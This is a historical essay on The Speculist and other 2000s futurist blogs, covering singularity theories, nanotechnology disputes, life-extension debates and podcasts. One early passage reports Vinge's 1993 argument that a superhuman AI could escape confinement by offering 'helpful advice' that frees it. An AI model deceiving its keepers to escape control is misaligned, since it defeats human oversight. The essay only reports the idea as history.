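# The Speculist and the futurist blogs of the 2000s

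## What The Speculist was, and the blogs around it

The Speculist was a blog about emerging technology and the future. Phil Bowermaster founded it and wrote it with Stephen Gordon. They were posting by autumn 2003, though the exact date of the first post is uncertain, and Bowermaster renamed the blog The World Transformed in January 2012. The blog ran mostly before AI safety became an organised field of research, when much of the discussion about machines overtaking human intelligence took place on blogs.

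On his later site, The World Transformed, Bowermaster described himself as an author and speaker with more than 25 years' experience of writing about emerging technologies. He offered to help organisations manage "accelerating change" and recommended "imagination, optimism, empathy, and humor". That biography dates from the end of The Speculist's run or later, so it is better evidence of how he later presented himself than of his aims in 2003. Both The Speculist and The World Transformed covered medicine. In February 2004 The Speculist commented on two dismissals from President Bush's bioethics council, according to Fight Aging!'s *Bioethics Council* (2004), which referred to "our friends at the Speculist". Years later, Bowermaster and Gordon devoted an episode of The World Transformed to the possibility that common drugs already on sale might lengthen human life considerably.

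### Two versions of the singularity

Much of this writing drew on the idea of the singularity, a predicted point at which smarter-than-human intelligence changes the world in ways we cannot foresee. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge made the case for it at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if such intelligence appeared before 2005 or after 2030.

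Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Someone might build a computer that was awake and more intelligent than any person, or a large network might "wake up" together with its users. Links between people and computers might become so close that the users counted as superhuman, or biologists might improve the human brain directly. The first three depended largely on better hardware, and hardware had improved steadily for decades.

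Vinge's central argument was that a greater-than-human intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still more intelligent entities, each in less time than the last. The statistician I. J. Good had described this runaway process in the 1960s as an "intelligence explosion". Vinge compared the change to the arrival of humans among animals. Natural selection tests a solution through the survival or death of the creatures that have it. People can test solutions in their heads thousands of times faster, and a superhuman mind would have a similar advantage over people. He therefore thought forecasting would fail at the singularity, and he reported that science-fiction writers already felt "an opaque wall across the future".

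He also said he could be wrong if single neurons do far more computing than most people assumed, since the machines of 1992 might then have been ten orders of magnitude less powerful than a brain. Hardware progress would then begin to level off in the early 2000s, because nobody would be able to automate the design work needed for further improvement. Machines would still be very powerful, but there would be no runaway improvement.

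If the singularity was possible, though, Vinge did not think anyone could prevent it. He argued that advances in automation bring such large economic or military advantages that if one country banned the work, another would do it. He also doubted that people could keep a superhuman machine confined. If it thought a million times faster than its keepers, it would have years of its own time for every few minutes of theirs, and could come up with "helpful advice" that would also set it free. He listed human extinction among the possible outcomes. Eliezer Yudkowsky later responded to the same danger with the idea of Friendly AI, advanced AI designed so that its goals stay good for humanity.

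Two of Vinge's asides are relevant to the blogs. He thought people working through the Internet might reach the singularity before any AI project did. He also expected radical ideas to spread faster as the singularity approached. In the 1960s, he said, they had taken decades to reach the general culture. By 1993 the delay seemed to him more like eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age.

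The inventor Ray Kurzweil reached a similar conclusion from the history of technology. *Ruminations on the Singularity*, a post on the British libertarian blog Samizdata, explained his "law of accelerating returns" as the claim that technological progress grows exponentially. The claim is persuasive mostly because of the arithmetic. A capacity that doubles every year grows about a thousandfold in ten years and a millionfold in twenty, so a machine that looks hopelessly weak can overtake a brain within a working life. Kurzweil also held that the doubling time itself had been shrinking. Glenn Reynolds wrote that people miss this because they imagine the future as a straight line, "steadily more of the same, only better", in a review of Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) that Zenpundit's *A Point of Singularity* excerpted.

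Kurzweil knew critics would object that a fast computer is not enough to make a mind. Reynolds, the law professor behind the blog Instapundit, interviewed him in 2005. In the extracts in Foresight Institute's *Reynolds interviews Kurzweil*, Kurzweil said that informed observers now largely accepted his hardware forecast and that the controversy had moved to the algorithms. He proposed copying them from the brain. He said that the resolution of brain scanning was doubling roughly every year and that scientists already had models of a couple of dozen brain regions, and he called it conservative to expect effective models of all of them by the mid-2020s. A blogger at Econlib (2005), who had raised the software objection himself, linked to the interview and remarked that Kurzweil had answered it "generically". That was fair, because Kurzweil had applied the same exponential curve to scanners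 as to hardware, and a sharper picture of neurons firing does not by itself reveal what they compute. When AI did advance quickly in the 2020s, it was by training networks on large amounts of data, not by reverse-engineering the brain.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson read the book as a forecast that people would transcend biology and upload their brains to computers by about 2045. In *The Singularity Is Far*, Aaronson (2008) granted that such things might happen within a century, but he thought them less likely than enthusiasts supposed and no excuse for neglecting war, poverty or disease.

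Vinge and Kurzweil used "singularity" somewhat differently. For Vinge it was the point where extrapolation stops working, but Kurzweil extrapolated past it and gave dates. Vinge also insisted that superhuman intelligence was the essence of the singularity, and that without such intelligence fast progress would bring only a glut of riches. Readers at the time noticed that the term was loose. In *One for the Copper Tops*, a 2004 discussion on the community site MetaFilter, one member reported a talk in which the novelist Bruce Sterling had complained that nobody clearly defined the singularity. Sterling's main point was that the theory assumes a great many people and institutions will let it happen. The podcaster who writes as kmoptimal recalled in 2026, in *I've Started Saying "The Singularity" Without Irony*, that biological immortality, mind uploading and simulated paradise had stuck to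 the term "like barnacles on a ship's hull", and that by the late 2000s he avoided using it.

### Transhumanism and molecular nanotechnology

Some of those added ideas came from transhumanism, the view that people should be free to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. Bostrom's *A History of Transhumanist Thought* traces this wish back to Gilgamesh, who finds a herb against death at the bottom of the sea and loses it to a snake, and to the alchemists and Taoists who looked for an elixir. The modern movement had its own texts by 1990, when the philosopher Max More wrote "Transhumanism: Towards a Futurist Philosophy", the earliest entry among the articles in The Rational Argumentator's *Resources on Indefinite Life Extension*. A transhumanist need not expect a singularity, but anyone who expected one within a few decades had another reason to want a longer life, because they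 might live to see it.

Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's proposal to build products atom by atom with molecular machines. According to Foresight Institute's *Nanotechnology in Perspective*, Drexler introduced the word "nanotechnology" in the mid-1980s for atomically precise manufacturing systems and their products. According to Project Syndicate's *It's a Smaller World*, he argued in his 1986 book *Engines of Creation* that the way to handle matter with such precision was to use machines of the same scale. In *Nanotechnology*, Eisenhart (1992) opened an interview with Drexler with a software maker's forecast of a desktop appliance that would make anything from a digital model.

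Just as The Speculist was getting started, Richard Smalley and Drexler were openly disputing whether such machines were possible. Smalley, a chemist who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize for the discovery of fullerenes, said they were not. Their exchange, in which neither persuaded the other, appeared that December in *Nanotechnology* (Baum, 2003), an article in a chemists' magazine. Smalley had objected that a device could not pick up and place single atoms, since its "fingers" would be too fat for the space and the atoms would stick to them. Drexler replied that his assemblers needed no fingers, just as enzymes and ribosomes build molecules precisely without them. Smalley then asked how an enzyme-like tool could work outside water, or make anything that living cells cannot. Drexler answered that machinery would hold reactive molecules in position and guide them together, and Smalley countered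 that mechanical pushing along a few directions does not control a chemical reaction.

The word "nanotechnology" meanwhile acquired a second, less ambitious meaning, and governments spent large research budgets on nanoscale materials that had little to do with Drexler's factories. Bloggers kept using the original meaning. A critic at Soft Machines' *The uses and abuses of speculative futurism* could explain many transhumanists' attachment to the idea only as group-think combined with wishful thinking. This criticism doesn't address whether the chemistry would work, but it does identify why the idea mattered to believers, who hoped molecular machines would provide both material abundance and a way to repair ageing bodies.

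### The neighbouring blogs

The best known of the blogs around The Speculist was Instapundit, which Reynolds wrote from the University of Tennessee. It mainly covered politics and news, and an author's note in the Winter 2006 issue of The New Atlantis listed it among the most popular blogs. *Instajournalism* (2003), a profile on Harvard's blog server, reports that Reynolds called himself a "techno-libertarian" and not a conservative. kmoptimal remembers considerable overlap between the libertarian and singularity communities, which makes Reynolds's combination of politics and futurism less surprising. He was also a director of the Foresight Institute, and Kurzweil was one of its advisers.

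The Foresight Institute, chaired by Drexler, existed to prepare the world for nanotechnology. A later institute post described the normal subject of its news blog, Nanodot, as "longer-term nanotechnologies such as molecular manufacturing". The institute also covered related causes, and one item recommended a wellness campaign because readers ought to live long enough to experience molecular nanotechnology themselves.

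Michael Anissimov's blog, Accelerating Future, dealt directly with the singularity and transhumanism. Anissimov thought very long life, superintelligence and material abundance would be extremely hard to achieve but were "seemingly inevitable" unless civilisation blew itself up or fell to a global fundamentalist dictatorship. He did not guarantee that they would arrive in his readers' lifetimes. These remarks appear in Amor Mundi's *Achievement of Superlative Futurology* (2009), a hostile post by the critic Dale Carrico. Carrico complained that loose talk of Drexler's nanotechnology had made it nearly impossible to discuss the regulation and funding of real nanoscale science.

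Fight Aging! had a narrower focus. Its author, who writes as Reason, is a technologist, not a biologist, according to The Rational Argumentator, which has reprinted him. In Fight Aging!'s *To Live is to Change, and So We See the End*, he said he had started an earlier site, the Longevity Meme, in 2001 because he wanted to do something about longevity science and writing was what he could do. He recalled that the work then was mainly persuading people to take the subject seriously. He was interested in the singularity so far as it touched on longevity, and Fight Aging!'s *Kurzweil, Radical Life Extension at the Futurist* directed readers to an article by Kurzweil and others for what it said about both subjects.

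The New Atlantis, a journal about technology and society, ran Futurisms, a blog with the opposite outlook, whose contributors wrote against transhumanism. In The New Atlantis' *The Crisis of Everyday Life*, they answered an attack from Bowermaster.

### How one blog sent readers to another

Many bloggers kept a blogroll, a list of recommended blogs in the margin of the page. The web developer Simon Willison mentioned in June 2003 that an outside service had run his since July 2002 (Willison, in *One year of blogging*). A blogroll is weak evidence of a tie between bloggers. It shows that one thought another worth reading, but seldom shows when a name was added, because a change to the margin usually altered every page at once, including old posts.

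A link inside a post is dated and often comes with a reason. The shortest posts were a link with a few words of comment, and Instapundit specialised in these. After Reynolds had taken on co-bloggers, a regular reader at Econlib estimated that the site put up almost 100 entries a day, many of them a link and one line. The science-fiction site Futurismic ran similar posts, but less often. The novelist Edward Willett quotes its description of its blog as short, opinionated introductions to material elsewhere (Willett).

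In a roundup, the blogger quoted what several others had said on one subject, as in the February 2004 post on the bioethics council. Roundups could also show readers the other side of a disagreement. For example, Foresight Institute's *Recent commentary*, which gathered opinions for the fiftieth anniversary of Richard Feynman's talk on manipulating atoms, quoted a newspaper article by Adam Keiper, the editor of The New Atlantis.

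In its early years, Nanodot relied on items that readers sent in. A typical one opened with a username and the word "writes", followed by the reader's own text. On one Foresight Institute page, a reader named brettl asks how to make the parts for a nanofactory, and another, iph1954, announces a paper, "Design of a Primitive Nanofactory". The second reader signed himself as Mike Treder, executive director of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which had published the paper, so a reader's item could also be an organisation's notice about its own work. The editors found some items themselves and put a joke above them. Foresight Institute's *Fictional polymaths debate destructive nanotech*, which pointed to an imaginary dialogue by Nick Bostrom, was headed "from the that's-a-long-time-from-now dept."

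A blog carnival was a regular collection of posts on one theme. Bloggers submitted their own work, and a host published the links together, usually with a different blog hosting each time. A small site could reach the host blog's readers this way without knowing anyone there, and contributors had good reason to send their own readers to the collection. Larger blogs could help with a brief mention. The writer Virginia Postrel's Dynamist Blog post *Carnival of the Future* announced one edition of a futurist carnival in a single sentence.

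## Links and shared causes, 2003 to 2005

### Instapundit's readers

Instapundit had a larger audience than any specialist blog about the future could expect. At the end of July 2003, Christopher Lydon's profile *Instajournalism* reported that it had reached up to 220,000 visits a day during the argument over the Iraq war, which Reynolds supported. Reynolds wrote the blog as an unpaid hobby and threatened to quit as soon as it felt like work. Many of his readers had presumably come for the war and politics, so a link about nanotechnology or ageing would have reached people who were not looking for either subject.

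Visits outnumbered readers, since someone who checked the site four times in a day counted four times. Most visitors also follow few of the links they see. But even if only one visit in a hundred led to a click, a link from Reynolds would have brought more than 2,000 visits, probably a very good day for a small blog.

No Instapundit post from 2003 to 2005 that links to The Speculist has come to light, so it is unknown whether, or how often, Reynolds sent readers there in those years. The only documented mention of Bowermaster on Instapundit dates from 1 July 2011, when Reynolds (2011) quoted him on a puzzling conversation with a phone company about what "unlimited" meant in his unlimited data plan.

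*What Foresight is about* reports that Nanodot, the Foresight Institute's blog, had just received 10% of its page views for the previous three months in a single day, about nine times the daily average. The figure is undated and probably comes from the end of the decade. The surge came after blogs about climate change picked up and shared a Nanodot post on climate history, "Some Historical Perspective", and The Speculist was not involved.

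The Nanodot writer tried to keep some of the new visitors, who had followed a link about past temperatures, by briefly introducing them to the institute's ideas. He made a case for molecular factories and told them that nanotechnology might one day let the economy grow by 70% a year, which would make climate change "look pretty trivial". The post has no figure for how many of them came back.

### Reynolds on nanotechnology and longer life

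In August 2003 Reynolds wrote openly that he would like to be smarter, even if it took a chip in his brain, and that he would like to be immune to cancer, AIDS and ageing. The political scientist Henry Farrell quoted the passage on Crooked Timber, a group blog by academics. In *Better, Fitter, Happier*, Farrell (2003) joked that Reynolds had "outed" himself as a transhumanist. He did not object to the wishes themselves, but he complained that Reynolds had treated sceptics as if they were in favour of AIDS and everyday stupidity, when some of them had serious, principled reasons for their doubts.

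Reynolds wrote about nanotechnology as a lawyer. That autumn the Harvard Journal of Law and Technology published his article *Nanotechnology and Regulatory Policy* (Reynolds, 2003), which compared three approaches to regulating the technology and ended with a list of "dos" and "don'ts". Part of the article covered guidelines for molecular nanotechnology from the Foresight Institute, where he was a director.

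Before the article came out, he spoke at a meeting of the US Environmental Protection Agency. In the extract in the Foresight Institute's *Reynolds on EPA nanotech meeting*, he said that only "true Molecular Nanotechnology" raised serious ethical or regulatory issues. He suspected that recent claims that it was impossible had more to do with fear of such scrutiny than with anything else. That may have been true of some people in the industry, but it doesn't answer Smalley's objections about the chemistry. Critics made the same kind of argument about transhumanists when they attributed belief in Drexler's machines to wishful thinking.

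Reynolds had some grounds for suspicion in November 2003, when Congress was completing a bill to fund nanotechnology research. The House had passed a version that required a study of molecular manufacturing, but the compromise version instead required a study of the feasibility of "molecular self-assembly". In self-assembly, molecules arrange themselves into a structure through their own shapes and attractions, without Drexler's machines. Chemists could already make this happen. In a column for the website Tech Central Station, Reynolds compared the study to one on whether integrated circuits were feasible, and hoped that officials would interpret the wording broadly.

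The journalist Howard Lovy followed the bill closely on his blog, NanoBot (2003). He first thought the clause would please supporters of molecular manufacturing, but within a week he retracted that and concluded that the wording was political. The next day he quoted a newsletter in which the NanoBusiness Alliance, a trade group, noted that the bill contained no elaborate study of "Drexler style molecular manufacturing" and thanked the people who had worked on it. The newsletter shows that the trade group was content with the change, but not who made it.

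On 19 November Lovy quoted the clause on self-assembly and added The Speculist's comment on it: "Damn. Too bad molecular manufacturing is impossible, or this would be really exciting." In the same post he thanked Reynolds of Instapundit and Tim Kyger, the Foresight Institute's representative in Washington, in connection with the final text of the bill. The post shows that Lovy was reading The Speculist, but not that he, Reynolds or Kyger was in touch with Bowermaster or Gordon.

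Small blogs also sent their readers to Instapundit. *Nanotech roundup*, posted on A Little Ludwig Goes Long Way on 8 December 2003, was a single sentence recommending Reynolds's "good set of links" on whether nanotechnology was feasible and safe. The blog's readers could reach that debate in two clicks.

In 2005 Reynolds wrote a review essay on longer life, "Live Long – And Prosper?", for the American Bar Association's law and technology journal. According to Fight Aging!'s *ABA Review Essay On Longevity Science* (2005), he saw a "harmonic convergence" of scholarship on the subject and thought there was now some reason to expect considerably longer lives in the fairly near future. He went further in his review of Kurzweil's book, excerpted on Zenpundit, where he called a future in which living to 300 would not be unusual plausible.

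### Bowermaster's quarrel with Michael Shermer

The clearest example of The Speculist's part in these arguments is a dispute over a magazine column. In October 2003 Michael Shermer, a well-known sceptic, wrote about life extension in his regular Scientific American column. Shermer (2003), in *Remember the Six Billion*, began by noting that about 106 billion people had been born since 50,000 BC and that all but the 6.3 billion then living had died. Since nobody lives much beyond 120, he reasoned, more than six billion people would die by 2123.

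Shermer then went through the proposed ways out:

- The physicist Frank Tipler expected a computer in the far future to resurrect everyone, but his scheme needed the universe to collapse eventually, and the data showed that it would not.
- Some people hoped to reprogram telomeres, the caps on chromosomes that limit how often a cell can divide. Shermer replied that ageing has many interacting causes, and that fixing one leaves the others.
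- Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, would leave a thawed body with cells like "mush".
- Replacing the body piece by piece ran into the rejection of transplanted organs, and replacing its cells and molecules needed technology that did not exist.
- On supplements and hormones he quoted three experts on ageing, who had written that nothing then on the market had been proved to slow it.

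He conceded that exercise, diet, sanitation and medicine had nearly doubled the average lifetime in a century. He thought this only meant that more people would live to nearly 120.

Bowermaster replied on The Speculist and also submitted an item to Nanodot, titled "Disputing SciAm Piece on Life Extension". It appears on a Foresight Institute page with other items from that autumn, including one from Lovy. Bowermaster told Nanodot's readers that Shermer was "having a little fun at the expense of the life extension movement". He quoted the start of Shermer's list and ended with the word "Continued". Nanodot was a sensible place to look for allies, because Shermer had made fun of rebuilding the body "nano-a-nano", which many of its readers hoped would happen.

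Fight Aging!'s *Following Up On The Shermer Article* (2003) summed up the reply on The Speculist as a complaint that Shermer was not fully aware of developments in the field. Reason, who wrote Fight Aging!, called this "a fair enough criticism" but thought Shermer's main point still stood. He took that point to be that far more had to be done to save the people then alive, and he blamed a lack of money and public interest. This reading was generous, since Shermer had advised people to make the most of the time they had until science found something.

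The two sides disagreed less about the facts than their tone suggests. Shermer's best evidence concerned products already on sale, and Reason had a low opinion of most of those too. In February 2004, on Fight Aging!, Reason complained of quackery and fraud in the "anti-aging" marketplace and said that the medicine he hoped for, such as replacement organs and stem-cell repairs, had not arrived. He called calorie restriction the only proven way to lengthen healthy human life, which overstated the evidence, because the findings of longer life came from animals. The two sides mainly disagreed about how soon laboratory research would lead to treatments. Bowermaster could point to recent research and Shermer to a long record of failure, but neither kind of evidence could show when treatments would arrive.

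Shermer's position held up better over the following decade. Shermer (2016) still cited a finding of "no convincing evidence" that any existing remedy slowed ageing in humans, and quoted a similar admission by the SENS Research Foundation, which campaigned for a cure. He thought the diabetes drug metformin showed some promise for keeping people healthy up to about age 120, but not for extending life beyond that.

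Bowermaster returned to the subject in January 2005, in response to Jay Fox's essay "Where's the Rage". In the extract in Fight Aging!'s *Phil Bowermaster on "Where's the Rage"* (2005), he argued that people had always fought death as a group, and that science, medicine and religion had come out of that fight. As individuals, though, they had needed to accept that they would die, because refusing would have been as pointless as refusing to accept gravity. He therefore expected most people to keep believing that ageing was inevitable until they met "some very youthful 80-120 year olds". He guessed that things would move very fast after that.

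Reason was more hopeful about persuading people in advance, and took the existence of an anti-ageing industry as a sign that people already looked ahead. Bowermaster disagreed in the comments, writing that the people who were interested now were like the very few who would have taken the Wright brothers seriously before they flew. Reason replied that advocates should assume they could speed things up, since many lives were at stake and there was "no significant downside". Reason called this "a Pascal's Wager", after Pascal's argument that belief in God is a good bet because there is so much to win and so little to lose. This is a reason to try, but it doesn't answer Bowermaster's point about when the public would follow. Campaigning and research also use up money and time that could go to other causes.

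Fight Aging! is The Speculist's best-documented connection in these years. Reason linked to The Speculist, quoted both of its writers, and published an article by Bowermaster on the Longevity Meme site, and Bowermaster replied to him on The Speculist.

### The President's Council on Bioethics

The February 2004 roundup on Fight Aging! drew in a wider set of blogs. Reason quoted six of them, and added his own comments, on President Bush's recent replacement of two members of his Council on Bioethics. Both had spoken well of therapeutic cloning, the cloning of embryos to obtain stem cells for treating disease. One was the biologist Elizabeth Blackburn, an expert on telomeres.

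James Hughes of Cyborg Democracy was the least worried. He had just come from a conference where speaker after speaker had dismissed the council and its "Luddites", and where a Commerce Department official had said that the new technologies would create American jobs. Reason disagreed because he thought the administration had already seriously damaged research on regenerative medicine. The official explanation was that the two members' terms had expired in January. The Corpus Callosum called this a lie of omission and quoted Blackburn's view that Bush was "stacking the council with the compliant".

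Stephen Gordon, writing on The Speculist, asked why Bush wanted a more compliant council. He reasoned that an undecided president would want to hear every view, so Bush must have already made up his mind and wanted to be able to tell Congress, "This bill I'm sponsoring is supported 100% by my Council on Bioethics." Bush had already limited federal money for stem-cell research, but some states were now willing to pay for it themselves. Gordon concluded that Bush was preparing to outlaw the research nationwide in his second term, because he could see no other reason for Bush to take such trouble over who sat on the council.

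Gordon offered no direct evidence of a plan, and a president might have other reasons, such as wanting advisers who would not embarrass him in an election year. But a ban was not far-fetched. Reason noted that a bill against most stem-cell research still needed only Senate approval, and that the administration was seeking a worldwide ban through the United Nations. Congress never passed the national ban.

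The other three blogs were shorter or angrier. One that Reason called Balkanization said the change had undermined whatever credibility the council had, and Calpundit was sarcastic about the council still having a few members who disagreed with the president. In Ruminate This, the parent of a child with type 1 diabetes hoped that stem cells would lead to a cure and accused Bush of rigging the council to please his religious supporters.

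Reason also mentioned that Reynolds was "working on" an article about the council, and he expected the press to publish some very cutting ones that week. The people in the roundup could share an interest in the same medical research without agreeing on much else. Hughes was a left-wing transhumanist, Calpundit was a liberal blog, and Reynolds was a libertarian who had backed Bush's war. But Reason quoted nobody who defended the council, and he ended by asking readers to write to their representatives and call for its abolition.

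### How far AI came into it

None of the passages in the roundup was about AI. The causes that connected The Speculist to other blogs in 2003 and 2004 were ageing, stem cells and nanotechnology. This partly reflects the sources, since Reason kept material on longevity and Lovy kept material on nanotechnology. Bowermaster and Gordon may have written about AI more often than other people's links suggest. The same people tended to appear in several of these discussions. When Reason listed the supporters of his "new school" of life extension in February 2004, he included Kurzweil and the founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, but his description of the new medicine relied on biology and faster data analysis, not on AI.

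AI became more prominent in 2005, largely because of Kurzweil. In a column about Kurzweil that year, Shermer doubted that anyone could extend trend lines far into the future. He thought that human-like machine intelligence could be a century away and immortality at least a thousand years. Fight Aging!'s *Knee-Jerk Skepticism* (2005) correctly complained that these figures rested only on Shermer's opinion, though Reason agreed with him about Kurzweil's supplements. AI advanced so quickly in the 2020s that Shermer's estimate of a century now looks much too long.

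By that autumn the singularity had also come up on Crooked Timber, where Farrell had teased Reynolds two years earlier. In *Singularity draft review*, the economist John Quiggin, posting as John Q (2005), shared a draft of his review of Kurzweil's book and asked readers to comment. He then added a note thanking them for their many useful comments and asking for more.

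## Podcast guests and a dispute with critics, 2006 to 2012

By 2009 Bowermaster and Gordon were also hosting FastForward Radio, a podcast that people could stream live or download later. The earliest firm evidence of the show is from that year, but the date of its first episode is uncertain. Gordon was also working as a lawyer in Shreveport, Louisiana, according to his entry in the Lifeboat Foundation's *Advisory Board*. He advised the foundation, a nonprofit that works on technological threats to human survival.

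On 5 December 2012 the guest was Nikola Danaylov, a blogger who calls himself Socrates. *FastForward Radio by The Speculist Puts Socrates In The Spot* (Socrates, 2012) describes an hour's conversation about why he had started his websites, technology and the singularity. He also tried out a book idea he had not shared before, that technology is "a magnifying mirror".

Danaylov's own podcast, Singularity 1 on 1, shared some guests with Bowermaster and Gordon's shows, including Anissimov and Aubrey de Grey, who campaigned for research to reverse ageing. Both men appear in the early episodes listed on Singularity Weblog. Danaylov also invited doubters, such as the writer Kevin Kelly, whose episode was titled "Technology Doesn't Want A Singularity".

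### Interviews and links

An interview is better evidence than a link that two people were in touch, because host and guest have to agree to it. A blogger can link to a stranger's page without the stranger ever noticing. In an interview, the host can ask what the guest meant, and the guest may say something new, as Danaylov did. Guests also had a reason to tell their own readers about the broadcast. Danaylov put the recording on his site, and the Foresight Institute announced episodes in advance.

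But listening to an interview takes most of an hour, while a reader can follow a link and judge the page in half a minute. Other bloggers also had to type out a recording to quote it, so the ideas in an episode probably did not spread much beyond its listeners.

The show may not have had many listeners. Some time after 2012, when it was going out daily, Bowermaster and Gordon claimed in The World Transformed's *Shaping the Future* that it drew up to 20,000 live listens, downloads and views a month. That is fewer than 700 a day, and they had good reason to give a high number because they were looking for sponsors. A single link from Instapundit at its wartime peak could have brought roughly three times as many visits.

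The sponsors could decide whether their interviews came out, which makes those later episodes closer to advertising. But the offer was new, and there is no sign of a similar arrangement on FastForward Radio.

### The Foresight conference and Michael Anissimov

In the weeks before a Foresight Institute conference in Palo Alto, FastForward Radio featured several of the speakers. The institute publicized the series in a notice on the day that Anissimov and the nanotechnologist Ralph Merkle were guests. The notice gives no year, but it lists the conference dates as 16 and 17 January, which fell on a weekend in 2010, so the broadcast was probably in December 2009. No recording or notes of it have been found, so it is unknown what the two men discussed.

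Anissimov was media director of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that researched Friendly AI and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. According to his biography on The World Transformed, he helped devise the Singularity Summit, a large annual conference, in 2005, when he was 21. The biography also lists press coverage of the institute during his time there, including a front-page article in TIME. That article came out in February 2011, so the biography was probably written that year or later.

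According to the same biography, Accelerating Future had more than 100,000 unique visitors a month, a figure that probably came from Anissimov. The figure is hard to compare with Instapundit's count of visits, because a unique visitor is counted only once a month, however often they return. Still, 100,000 was a large audience for a blog on such a narrow subject.

In no known post did Accelerating Future and The Speculist answer each other. The broadcast with Merkle is the best evidence of a tie between them. It suggests that by the end of 2009 Bowermaster and Gordon were in direct contact with the person who handled the Singularity Institute's publicity.

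### The World Transformed interviews

Bowermaster and Gordon also ran special interview series under the title The World Transformed. The first, in 2009, was a basic introduction to the changes they expected. The second began on 29 June 2011, and they planned to interview 30 guests, some in panels and some alone. On the series website, they said they wanted to look more closely at what the changes would mean for individuals, civilisation and the species.

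The hosts had a set of questions for every guest. They asked each one to choose a current or coming transformation that people should focus on, and to explain what to do about it, "What's in it for us if we get it right?" and what the risks were if we did not. This made it easy for listeners to compare a nanotechnologist's priorities with those of an expert on ageing. But the set included no question about how likely a transformation was, or what would count as evidence that it was not coming.

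The World Transformed thanked four partners for their support, namely the Foresight Institute, the SENS Foundation, the transhumanist organisation Humanity+, and Singularity University, which taught leaders about fast-moving technologies at a NASA campus in Silicon Valley. It is unclear whether the partners gave money or only publicity. All four wanted the public to take such technologies seriously, and Bowermaster and Gordon had little reason to question their guests harshly.

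Christine Peterson, the president and co-founder of the Foresight Institute, appeared on the podcast on 13 July 2011 with J. Storrs Hall, a former president. The institute's announcement, *Foresight on Internet radio*, explained that computers had made information digital by arranging patterns of electrons precisely, and that the next step would be systems that arranged molecules just as precisely. This presented Drexler's molecular nanotechnology as the continuation of a change that listeners had already lived through. The comparison makes the idea more familiar, but it leaves out Smalley's objection. A computer can handle any pattern of bits in the same way, whereas each arrangement of molecules has its own chemistry.

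Peterson had long explained nanotechnology to outsiders. According to her biography on The World Transformed, she tried to clarify the difference between commercial products already on the way and the "Next Industrial Revolution" she expected within a few decades. She had written a book on nanotechnology in 1991 and was credited with coining the term "open source software".

Peterson talked to Bowermaster and Gordon again after 2012. The topics listed on The World Transformed include "the end of the nanotechnology debate" and how nanotechnology, open source software and AI were related. By then she was an adviser to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The use of that name dates the episode, because the Singularity Institute adopted it in 2013. Listeners could get half-price tickets to a Foresight Institute weekend with the code "transformed".

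The only documented episode with de Grey also dates from after 2012. The World Transformed said it was about why so many people defend ageing when it is what is most likely to kill them. De Grey called this attitude the "pro-aging trance". Bowermaster had offered a kinder explanation in 2005, arguing that accepting death was sensible while nobody could do anything about it.

### The dispute with Futurisms

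In autumn 2009 Charles T. Rubin and Ari N. Schulman started Futurisms, The New Atlantis's blog, to argue with people who hoped to remake human nature through technology. A writer at the religious journal First Things recommended the blog. He considered these futurists a fringe group but repeated the founders' reason for debating them, that they "are not unconnected to the central aims of the modern scientific project".

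Not every futurist resented the attention. Schulman reported on the Singularity Summit in New York that October and found it "rather conventional", with dry talks and slides and an audience that seemed most excited during the breaks. A futurist blogger quoted the report in *Singularity Summit Postscript* (2009) and called Schulman's view a "useful counterpoint" to the movement's "gee whiz futurism".

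Bowermaster criticised Futurisms on The Speculist. The bloggers at The New Atlantis replied in "The Crisis of Everyday Life" that he had "fired a volley across our bow" and that his post contained "a few misrepresentations". His post and the rest of the reply have not been found, so exactly what they disagreed about is unknown. The wider disagreement is much better documented, because the critics set out their case elsewhere and other transhumanists answered them.

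A reviewer in The New Atlantis had made that case at length a few years earlier, in an essay on four books from 2004 and 2005. One was by James Hughes. Fight Aging! had quoted his report on the mood at a conference as part of its roundup on the bioethics council. The reviewer accused all four writers of a "rhetoric of extinction" that made the replacement of human beings sound attractive and unstoppable. They began with sick and disabled people, whom everyone wants to help, and then argued that whatever restores a lost ability can also extend a normal one.

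The reviewer thought this argument undermined itself, because calling someone ill assumes a standard of health. If that standard is the reason to welcome a treatment, it can also be a reason to refuse changes that go far beyond it. One of the four writers, Michael Chorost, was glad that an implant had given him something close to normal hearing, and did not complain that he still couldn't hear the high pitches that dogs can.

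The reviewer also objected that Hughes and another writer, Ramez Naam, saw only problems of safety and unequal access. Naam expected enhancements to become cheaper, as laser eye surgery had, but dying people will not be content to wait for a life-prolonging treatment to get cheaper. Neither writer systematically considered what a bad person might do with an implant that could switch on rage or sexual desire. Joel Garreau did describe a disastrous future, but one caused by technology failing or getting out of control. The reviewer thought that a future in which everyone got what they wanted might also be terrible.

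That last objection applies to the questions Bowermaster and Gordon wrote in 2011. They asked about the rewards of getting a transformation right and the risks of getting it wrong, but not whether success itself might be bad. The reviewer also charged that transhumanists treated the future of technology as entirely a matter of individual choice. That charge fits Bowermaster and Gordon less well, since their questions also covered what society should do.

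Kyle Munkittrick made a good reply for the transhumanists on his blog Pop Transhumanism. A contributor to Futurisms had posted a picture of the actress Audrey Hepburn to start a debate about what makes a good human being. Munkittrick asked what had been good about her. She had smoked and suffered miscarriages, and he asked whether remedying the miscarriages would have lessened her. He also argued that ideas of goodness change over time, and that transhumanism only extends qualities, such as intelligence, that people have long admired.

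The contributor replied in The New Atlantis that wishing Hepburn had been spared her miscarriages might make Munkittrick "a nice guy" but did not make him a humanist. The contributor thought that transhumanists had little interest in human excellence, expected growing human power to make it obsolete, and regarded every idea of it as merely the opinion of its time.

This did not answer Munkittrick's question. If Hepburn would have been no worse without the miscarriages, then some human limits add nothing to human excellence, and the critics need to explain which ones do. But agreeing to remove one kind of suffering does not settle how far to change people, or into what. Transhumanists also need some idea of a good life to decide that. The underlying disagreement is about whether any standard of human flourishing is independent of what people want.

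Bowermaster's 2005 remarks about death suggest he was closer to Munkittrick, since he saw no loss in people giving up the belief that ageing is inevitable. A critic could reply that giving up an attitude may still leave people worse off.

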